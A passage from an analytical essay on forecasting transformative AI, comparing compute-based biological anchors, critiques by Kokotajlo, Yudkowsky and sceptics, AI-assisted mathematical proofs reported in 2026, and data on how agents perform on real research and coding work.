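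Here is an example with invented inputs. Suppose the report is 10,000 tokens long and a human reader needs 20 times as much text as the ideal judge. The ideal judge must then stay unsure for 500 tokens, which requires a gap of 0.0092. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, the gap is about 0.11 at 10^26 FLOP and shrinks by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. Reaching 0.0092 takes seven such increases, for a total of 10^33 FLOP.

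This bound is very sensitive to its inputs. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data and got slightly different exponents, which lower the bound to about 5 × 10^30. With the original exponents, it falls to about 3 × 10^28 if readers need 100 times as much text as the ideal judge instead of 20 times. If the report is ten times longer, the bound rises by 6.5 orders of magnitude. (We would need to measure agents to find out whether the compute required for real agentic work rises that steeply with length.) The method replaces Cotra's unknown horizon with measurable quantities, but until someone measures them, the range is hardly narrower.

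The bound may also be far too high. To imitate human writing well enough to fool a judge, a model must reproduce habits and mistakes that don't help it do the work. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding, whether or not it sounds like a person. But writing a convincing research report is not the same as running the months of experiments behind it, and a reader who needs 100 times as much text as an ideal judge may miss the errors that matter.

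### The argument for the lower orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, accepted Cotra's framework but thought the distribution put the required compute too high. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagines that every computer becomes 10^12 times faster in 2016. DeepMind then trains AlphaStar with 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23, and OpenAI scales up GPT-3 by the same factor. He describes five projects that would become possible, including a far larger game-playing agent, a huge language model combined with evolutionary search, and artificial evolution of whole populations. He then asks how likely it is that none of the five would work.

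Kokotajlo at first gave a 90% probability that 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute would be enough, then lowered it to 80% after hearing objections. The median of Cotra's combined distribution is close to the same level, 10^35, so the two disagreed about how much probability belongs below that level.

If there is an 80% chance that TAI needs no more than 12 additional OOMs of compute, spreading that chance evenly gives each OOM 6.7% and the first six together 40%. A forecaster who accepts the 80% but gives the first six only a few percent would have to believe that TAI very probably needs between six and twelve more OOMs, and it is hard to see what evidence could support such a specific belief. Among Cotra's anchors, only the Lifetime Anchor, with its 5% weight, has a median within the first six.

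The 80% is the weak point. Critics pointed out that Kokotajlo's examples describe what goes into each project and leave the reader to assume an impressive result. GPT-3's budget would have covered a smaller version of the evolutionary search, but nobody had shown that it would do anything useful. One critic estimated that a search for a working simulation of a nematode's 302 neurons would cost about $3, and asked why there was still no convincing simulated worm if brute force works on brains. Kokotajlo replied that a worm's genes may specify each neuron individually, which would make worms harder to copy per neuron than people.

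Kokotajlo also considered why 12 OOMs might not be enough, and put about 20% on scaling laws levelling off too early and 10% on long-horizon training being unavoidable. Someone persuaded by Cotra's argument about meta-learning would put the second probability much higher, which would weaken the case for the lower OOMs.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thought that no such calculation could work. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue that begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for around 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers would reach that speed by then. Supercomputers had passed it by 2002, but human-level AI did not follow.

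Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the available compute, and not knowing either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

Yudkowsky thinks that knowing how much the brain computes doesn't help much in estimating how much computation it would take to build a mind. A sufficiently skilled designer could do it with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous amount in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence with less computation. The brain is also about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. But a designer who knows too little might need far more computation than the brain uses, and nobody can say how much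 more without knowing what the designer is missing.

Cotra's model represents growing knowledge as a steady fall in the compute required. Yudkowsky expected less steady progress, such as a new method that would make the old estimates irrelevant. If existing methods were not going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. So even someone who accepts all six anchors has a reason to expect AI before 2052. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) complained that bad timelines, with Cotra's 30-year median as the prime example, had controlled where funding went. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky recalled the original reply to Cotra as beginning "You don't know, I don't know".

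Defenders of the 2020 report replied that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions it did not make. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had already conceded most of the specific weaknesses that critics found. He valued the method for setting limits, as the title of his *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* suggests. Cotra estimated that evolution used roughly 10^41 FLOP to produce human intelligence, so it would be surprising if AI needed much more.

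Karnofsky's defence of the range is reasonable, but it weakens the median. If new methods can only lower the compute requirement, TAI is fairly likely to have arrived by 2052, and the defence doesn't support people who quoted that year as a best guess of when it will arrive.

### What the 2020 report got right and wrong

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with expecting that progress would come mainly from compute, that companies would build giant data centres, and that the gains would be fairly smooth. Cotra's forecast date was wrong mostly because she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's later data put the figure at 3.

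Cotra's main source had measured progress on a single image-recognition task, where the compute required halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for TAI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and this task was easy. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least thought.

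Combined with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 years at the faster rate, instead of 22 at the forecast one. Alexander cites a 2025 review in which John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson, and the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

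Cotra's model had wide distributions for the compute required but wrongly used single values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had criticised this and called the model overconfident. Using distributions for those inputs too would have raised the small probability the forecast gave to early dates.

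*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is too lenient on the method. Rough estimates work when every factor is roughly right. If five factors are each off by about a factor of two, their errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. The rebuttal argues that the anchors are not even roughly right, and that averaging them helps only if the process that produced them is sound. It takes the use of nematodes as proof that the process was unsound, since how much a worm computes has no bearing on how humans became intelligent.

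Alexander answers this kind of criticism by saying that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. His answer holds for the median but not for the width of the range, which comes largely from the extremes and is the whole basis for saying that the requirement is unknown over many OOMs. Anyone who drops the evolution anchor should also be more confident that TAI is possible this century.

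Alexander and the rebuttal also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Alexander thinks it hasn't, and treats the reasoning models of 2024 as a kink in the trend too small to matter over twelve OOMs. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that these models are just what Yudkowsky had in mind. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, only two and a half times as much as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. Much of the improvement came from using more inference compute. A commenter replied that this was a one-off gain worth about two years of progress, because using ever more inference compute soon costs more than hiring a person.

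The compute framework is still useful, even though reasoning models were a new method. Forecasters can count their effect as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, though its size depends heavily on the task. A stronger point in Yudkowsky's favour is that the 2020 forecast gave too late a date, as he had said it would. Alexander grants this but notes that deep learning succeeded quickly, so nobody had to replace it.

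The record since 2020 is also evidence about the horizon length. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon is the length of the samples it learns from. A model could learn from samples lasting seconds and still do tasks lasting days, if its skills carry over. Alexander takes METR's results to rule out the short-horizon version, because models already do tasks that take people hours and are not yet AGI, but the results don't rule it out by themselves. Skills do seem to have carried over in roughly this way. By the rebuttal's estimate, more than half of GPT-5's training compute went into pretraining, where feedback comes with every token, yet the model could do many tasks that take people hours. Reinforcement learning supplied some longer samples, so the evidence favours the lower rows of the table of mixed samples, where long samples are rare.

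Both ends of Cotra's range now look less likely. If effective compute has kept growing 10.7-fold a year from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That exceeds the Lifetime Anchor's median, yet TAI has not arrived. It is still about two orders of magnitude below the Short Horizon Anchor's median. The Long Horizon and Evolution Anchors, at the high end, have lost support because models learned to do long tasks without needing mostly long training samples.

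The longer-horizon anchors remain somewhat plausible. Cotra expected long horizons because TAI would have to learn an unfamiliar job over months, as a new employee does. METR's agents start each task afresh, so even a model that finishes a week's work may have learned nothing from the week before. If that ability requires samples lasting months, the Medium Horizon Anchor's median is still more than five orders of magnitude away, and the Long Horizon Anchor's is about nine away.

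## The view that a new method is needed first

Some researchers think weaknesses like this inability to learn from one week to the next come from the way language models work, so more compute won't fix them and the breakthrough has to be a new method. They disagree about what that method must provide: a way to stay on target far from familiar problems, lasting learning on the job, better generalisation from few examples, or a model of the physical world.

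### Templates and inferential distance

A model may do one task very well but fail at a similar one that would be easy for anyone who could do the first. Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, takes this as evidence that models have memorised many templates rather than learned general skills. On this account, they can solve problems whose solutions were in their training data, and very similar problems, but little else.

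As a long project goes on, it resembles the model's templates less. Suppose a model is redesigning a trading tool at an unfamiliar firm. On the first day, the job resembles thousands of others. Three weeks in, it is mostly about this firm's odd data formats, the decisions already taken and the reasons for them, and describing it in terms of standard problems would take many pages. Ruthenis calls this gap an inferential distance, and thinks that genuine agency means staying on target across long ones. More training adds templates, so a model gets further before it goes off target. Ruthenis had expected reasoning models to discover a compact procedure that works at any length, but thought they had acquired only a fixed horizon, which takes steeply more compute to extend.

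Several of the essay's predictions are easy to test. It predicted that reinforcement learning would produce reliable tools for fixed environments but would not generalise much beyond tasks whose results are easy to verify. Larger models would bring subtle improvements, and reports of AI innovating on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. A different approach would probably arrive in the 2030s, five to fifteen years away "at a rough guess". Ruthenis also doubted that longer chains of reasoning would lead to AI solving mathematics, but added that if they did, the rest of the forecast might be invalid.

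When Ruthenis wrote this, in March 2025, the best model METR had measured had a 50% horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 the figure was about a working week. A defender could reply that each model still has a fixed horizon, only a longer one. But then the theory predicts only that each extension will take more compute, which forecasters who expect compute to be enough can accept. Doubts like these were common in 2025. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says that many experts changed their minds early in 2026 and began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

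### Learning on the job

Continual learning means learning from experience on the job and retaining what was learned. Today's models do most of their learning before release. After that their parameters usually stay fixed, and a model can use information about a user's project only if it is in the text the model is given. In a 2025 essay on why he expected AGI later than many of his podcast guests, Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt, writing down what went wrong, and handing the notes to the next student, who has never played. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

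A model with a context window of a million tokens can hold a little over half a working month of experience. At three tokens a second, Cotra's figure for human reading, a month of 167 working hours comes to 1.8 million tokens. An agent can write notes and start again with a clean window, but it will leave out whatever it didn't know would matter.

METR found a 5- to 18-fold gap between newcomers to its code and the people who maintain it, which gives a rough idea of how much this learning helps. A model that matches METR's timed experts performs like someone in their first week, so a firm that replaced a maintainer with it might lose most of the advantage of experience.

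More compute might still be enough. Developers could retrain a model every night on the day's work, though training on new material tends to damage older skills. They could also train models on projects long enough that the models learn to take good notes, much as Cotra expected ordinary training to produce meta-learning. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that neither imitation nor reinforcement learning can really duplicate continual learning, however much text the model has in view. The reader quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who believes that developers cannot turn present post-training into a real continual learning algorithm, but nobody has shown that this is impossible. Still, time horizons barely measure continual learning, so rising horizons are weak evidence against the argument.

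### Sutskever on ideas, LeCun on architecture

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI had returned to an "age of research". From 2020 to 2025, he said, companies could reliably improve their models by spending more, so they had little reason to look for another method. By late 2025, in his view, they had plenty of compute but too few ideas. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

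Sutskever thinks models generalise much worse than people. He describes a coding model that fixes a bug and introduces a second one, then fixes the second and brings back the first. He compares models to a student who becomes the best competitive programmer after 10,000 hours of practice, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He argues that this is partly because companies choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind. He expected present methods to keep improving and then fall short, and gave 5 to 20 years, or 2030 to 2045, for a system that learns as well as a person. Because his forecast allows for years of further improvement, it is hard to refute in 2026.

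Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta to found a company around his own approach, would replace the architecture. He argues that a model writing one token after another accumulates errors, and that text contains too little information about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the child's optic nerves, at two megabytes a second, have carried about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model.

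LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture, converts each observation into a compact summary and predicts the summary of what comes next. It ignores unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. To act, the system would test sequences of actions in this internal model and pick the one with the best predicted result. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that the current kind of language model would remain useful for three to five years. That March he predicted that scaling would produce something like a gigantic memory with good retrieval, which could answer almost any reasonable question but could not invent solutions to new problems.

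### The Riemann hypothesis and local smoothing

The proofs of autumn 2026 test that last prediction. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function within a certain vertical strip lie on the line down its middle. These zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from its predicted value. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 a research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but improved a related bound. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved".

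On 6 October OpenAI published proofs for hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that one of the proofs ruled out zeros in the outer eighth of the critical strip on each side, where earlier work had ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, started from another argument that OpenAI published that day. Working with Claude, he had a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by 16 November, according to the timeline in his announcement, as summarised in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

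Alpöge supplied the plan. He had found a simplified setting in which two different ideas worked together, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. The proof is based on one by Sergei Stepanov for a version of the hypothesis about polynomials. Stepanov built a function that vanishes many times over at each point he wanted to count, which limits how many such points there can be. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times over. Claude suggested getting the same effect with a chain of "theta lifts", a construction from modern number theory. The chain has about √X links for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million needs about a thousand. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it.

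The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Reviewers had to make sure that the code proved the right statement and did not exploit a bug in Lean. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched a statement experts had already vetted. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein ran a further check on the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

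This is long-range reasoning, since one false lemma could have invalidated everything built on it. But the line count overstates how long the chain of reasoning had to be. Within five days there was a 76,000-line version, less than 0.5% of the original length, that also passed Rubinstein's checks.

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, states that a wave can focus very sharply but only briefly, so that at a typical moment the focusing is far weaker than the worst case. Yang Liang (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site DoNews, reports that mathematicians settled the two-dimensional case in 2019, and that OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension by constructing a new auxiliary differential equation. The model produced the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. Two other central conjectures follow from the result. Much of the human work came afterwards.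 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

Leech and colleagues estimate that each result in the October batch, which does not include local smoothing or the Riemann proof, took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The model succeeded at least partly on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000. A hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters would use 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP to process 20 million tokens, about a six-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Some results took far more effort, such as the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, which took OpenAI's agents 88 hours according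 to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026).

LeCun's claim that scaled-up language models could not invent solutions to new problems looks wrong, at least for mathematics. Ruthenis's theory is also in doubt, though it could be defended by arguing that Claude recombined templates on a huge scale. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes a number theorist who thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. But the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If recombination can supply such a connection, having only templates does not limit a model much.

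OpenAI's model still fails on nine problems in ten, so mathematics is not "solved". But the condition Ruthenis set for doubting the rest of the forecast is now at least partly met.

The proofs provide much less evidence about continual learning. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and presumably kept track of much of the work between sessions. The Lean library also served as a memory, because once Lean has accepted a lemma, nobody has to recall why it is true. An employee four weeks into a messy project has no such library. The proofs also don't show that a model can learn a new field from a few examples, which is the ability Sutskever thinks is missing.

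### Work that no program can check

The sceptics' best reply is that a program can check a proof but not a business strategy or a research agenda. A checker gives a model unlimited practice with reliable feedback during training, and it catches mistakes before later steps depend on them. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) suggests that we could end up with AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. Ruthenis predicted roughly this boundary.

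There is some sign of it in mathematics. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof OpenAI released for Navier–Stokes does not match the written proof that accompanies it. The Lean proof had to pass a checker, but the written proof did not have to match it.

However, Lean checks whether a step is valid and not whether it leads anywhere. When Claude proposed a chain of √X theta lifts, no program could have confirmed that the idea was worth pursuing, and the search must have involved many such choices. Some judgement about direction therefore seems to develop without an automatic mark for each decision. Unchecked proofs have also held up fairly well so far. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, yet four days after the release OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14. (Four days is not long to read 722 papers.)

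Eliezer Yudkowsky draws nearly the same distinction as the sceptics between testable and untestable tasks but reaches the opposite conclusion. In a post Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Much of AI research fits that description, since a developer can measure whether a change makes training cheaper. Designing a good evaluation doesn't fit it, and METR found that even the best model was only marginal at this. If progress in AI depends mainly on the testable part, the sceptics could be right that current methods won't master tasks like planning a wedding, but still be wrong about how soon AI will do so.

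Unchecked work also requires consistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 85.8%, and the weaker models did far worse.

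This is weaker evidence for a missing method than it first appears. Four independent answers, each 97% likely to be right, would all be right 89% of the time, so a small error rate explains much of the drop. The types of mistake are better evidence. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. That fits LeCun's complaint about learning mostly from text better than Ruthenis's account of models losing track over many steps, because counting mugs takes few steps.

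### Why a missing idea is hard to date

Forecasters can extend trends in compute or task length, but they have no such trend for an idea that nobody has had yet. Past discoveries are little help. We could count the transformer (2017) and reasoning models (2024) as the two new methods since deep learning took off in 2012. If such methods arrive at random at a constant average rate, two in 14 years is consistent with anything from one every two years to one every 58 years, at 95% confidence. Even that range assumes that the missing idea is about as hard to find as those two were.

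Spending isn't much of a guide either. As Sutskever points out, researchers built the first transformer with at most 64 chips, so the next important method could come from a small group whose work wouldn't show up in any chart of data centres.

Suppose a forecaster takes ten years, the middle of Ruthenis's range, as the median wait. If the hazard rate (the chance of the discovery in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet) is constant, the chance of the discovery within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/10). That gives a 10% chance that it comes within 18 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 33 years. Now suppose AI systems do much of the searching and multiply the hazard rate, starting today.

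| Hazard rate compared with the past | Chance of the idea within 3 years | Median wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 19% | 10 years |
| 2 times | 34% | 5 years |
| 5 times | 65% | 2 years |
| 10 times | 88% | 1 year |

Someone can therefore believe that present methods will never be enough and still expect the breakthrough before 2030. Something similar happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and just before the announcement the forecast on Metaculus was 2035. Forecasters who thought the problem needed a new idea may have been right but still underestimated how quickly AI would help find one.

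The missing method may also develop through a series of smaller innovations. Ruthenis doubts this because nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. A critic replied that entrants in a public contest to train a small language model faster had achieved a 15-fold speedup through 21 separate innovations. If continual learning develops this way, its progress will look like an ordinary trend, which forecasters could extrapolate once they had a good measure of it.

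Finding a learning method could also take longer than finding a proof, because methods can take longer to test. Lean can check even an enormous proof within a day or so. Researchers can quickly test whether a new method trains a small model with less compute, but to find out whether it lets a model learn a job over six months, they may have to watch the model do the job for six months, however many candidate methods AI proposes.

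## The view that real work will lag far behind benchmarks

On this view, models will keep improving with present methods, without needing a new idea, but real work will take decades to change because jobs include much that benchmarks leave out and organisations adapt slowly. Part of this view has become testable since OpenAI and Google began publishing data on how their own staff use AI agents.

### Erdil's case for twenty years

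In 2025 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that full automation of remote work, meaning any job that someone could do from home, was about 20 years away, with roughly a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. Erdil complained that people with short timelines rarely say which trend they are extrapolating. No benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work, and labour's share of the US economy changes so slowly that extrapolating it would put full automation a century or more away.

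Erdil preferred to extrapolate the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia. He estimated that the world's remotable jobs pay about $20 trillion a year, which Nvidia's revenue would reach in seven or eight years at a constant growth rate. But he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before the growth rate fell by a factor of ten. He forecast that Nvidia's growth rate would fall by about 30% each time its revenue doubled.

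Erdil said the exact 30% figure was not essential, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |

Only the last row takes more than two decades, so the forecast depends heavily on how sharp the slowdown is.

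Erdil's second argument is that AI will become slower and more expensive as people give it agentic, long-context and multimodal work (involving images or sound as well as text). He bases this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, are much easier for machines than things evolution has trained us to do well. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic. Erdil estimated that they were about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at agentic work such as compiling a research report from the web. If the pattern continues, the last tasks to be automated will be the ones where AI saves the least.

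He therefore expected AI to need at least as much inference compute as the brains of the people it replaces. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 were equivalent to about four million people. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, then in 20 years spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. Yudkowsky's objection to the biological anchors applies here too, since a well-designed system might do the same work with far less computation than a brain.

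Third, Erdil doubted that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software would run fast for long without extra hardware. Besides ideas, researchers need real-world data and compute for experiments, and some improvements work only at large scale, so small experiments can't reveal them. He also thought a researcher's job was about as messy as other remote jobs, and so not much easier to automate. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

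Erdil's 2045 forecast is for full automation of remote work, which is much harder to achieve than the Superhuman AI Researcher that the AI Futures Project forecasts for 2027. This explains some of the gap between the dates. The rest comes from disagreement, mostly about this third argument.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar timescale in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and adoption, which moves only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor do not use "normal" to mean unimportant, and in a follow-up that September they stressed that they did not mean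 predictable either.

This argument is compatible with fast progress on benchmarks. Refuting it would take a great deal of evidence from actual workplaces, and recent results have not changed Kapoor's mind. Newsroom America reports that when METR published its November update, he said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### What happens when OpenAI's researchers delegate

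The lag should be short at OpenAI, because its staff know the tools well and much of their work is software. The company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described how it measures agents' success on the tasks its staff actually give them. An AI agent classifies each task as a success or failure where it can find out what happened. A task's length is an estimate of how long it would take a person. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

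The published success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removes many open-ended tasks, where success is hard to define and where METR also found models weakest. On the remaining tasks, success generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

The follow-up of 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used an updated method and counted successes without human intervention.

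| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

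Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than agents at coming up with ideas.

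The staff clearly find the agents useful despite these faults. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Over 250 working days that would come to $600,000, which is what a well-paid employee costs.

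Erdil predicted that agentic work would be expensive, and these bills are consistent with that. They don't show that a given task costs more than it used to, because researchers were running more agents for longer and choosing more expensive models. OpenAI also pays less than list price for its own models.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the intern works under human direction and the 35% counts only tasks that agents finished without it. A manager who checks in a few times a day may get several days' work out of an agent that would usually fail if left alone.

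### How Naam's ratios are built

Three days after the November report, the writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures, and similar ones that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company. He then took three benchmark-based time horizons that forecasters use and divided them by these internal estimates.

| Benchmark-based 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
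| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferred for the matching model from its score on the capabilities index (ECI) | 33 | 41 |
| Projected in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Inferred from the ECI for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is plausible because fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for October, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

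The benchmark side of the ratio is less certain. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from the ECI, not from a METR measurement, and it looks too high. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours in February, so reaching 26.7 hours by September would take a doubling every month and a half, far faster than any trend METR has reported. In its November update, METR estimated that the best models can finish tasks about a working week long. If that is their 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, the 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours. The ratio for OpenAI would then fall from 133 to between 33 and 50.

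METR and OpenAI may also count human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who knows the code, its 12-minute tasks would take METR's experts between one hour and 3.6 hours. This difference alone would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. It would vindicate the benchmark as a measurement but not as a guide to replacing staff, who already know the code.

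Naam discusses another objection in an addendum, that some tasks are impossible. Every task in METR's suite has a solution, but researchers may ask for things nobody could do, or leave out information the agent needs. If one delegated task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to score 80% overall. On a curve as shallow as October's, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of nearly three.

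These corrections could account for most of the 33-fold gap, though nobody has published the data needed to apply them properly. Some gap very probably remains. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, though readers disagreed about what that result meant.

### Faster coding, but not many more releases

Experiments and statistics on software developers provide a separate check because they measure results rather than task length. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial they expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which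 staff estimate their own speedup, including those behind some of the 2027 forecasts.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up materially. In its follow-up trial, AI cut task times by 18% for developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. These figures probably understate the savings, because developers who expected AI to help tended to opt out of the study or withhold tasks from it. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so time per task is no longer a good measure of their output. METR considers this kind of trial unreliable for these reasons. An essay from the spring of 2026, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI was making research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

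Much of AI's speedup of coding does not reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

A simple bottleneck could explain these numbers. If coding makes up a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding s times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of:

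1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A 180% increase means s = 2.8, and output rises by 30% if f is about 0.36. With the same f, even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 56%. The remaining time goes on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing it, and agreeing that it is ready. OpenAI's September report makes the same point about research, where the hardest tasks to automate take up a growing share of people's effort.

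The lag could end if AI also starts to do the reviewing and testing. In the formula, this raises f, and output can rise quickly without any further improvement in coding. At f = 0.9 and the same s, output would be 2.4 times as high.

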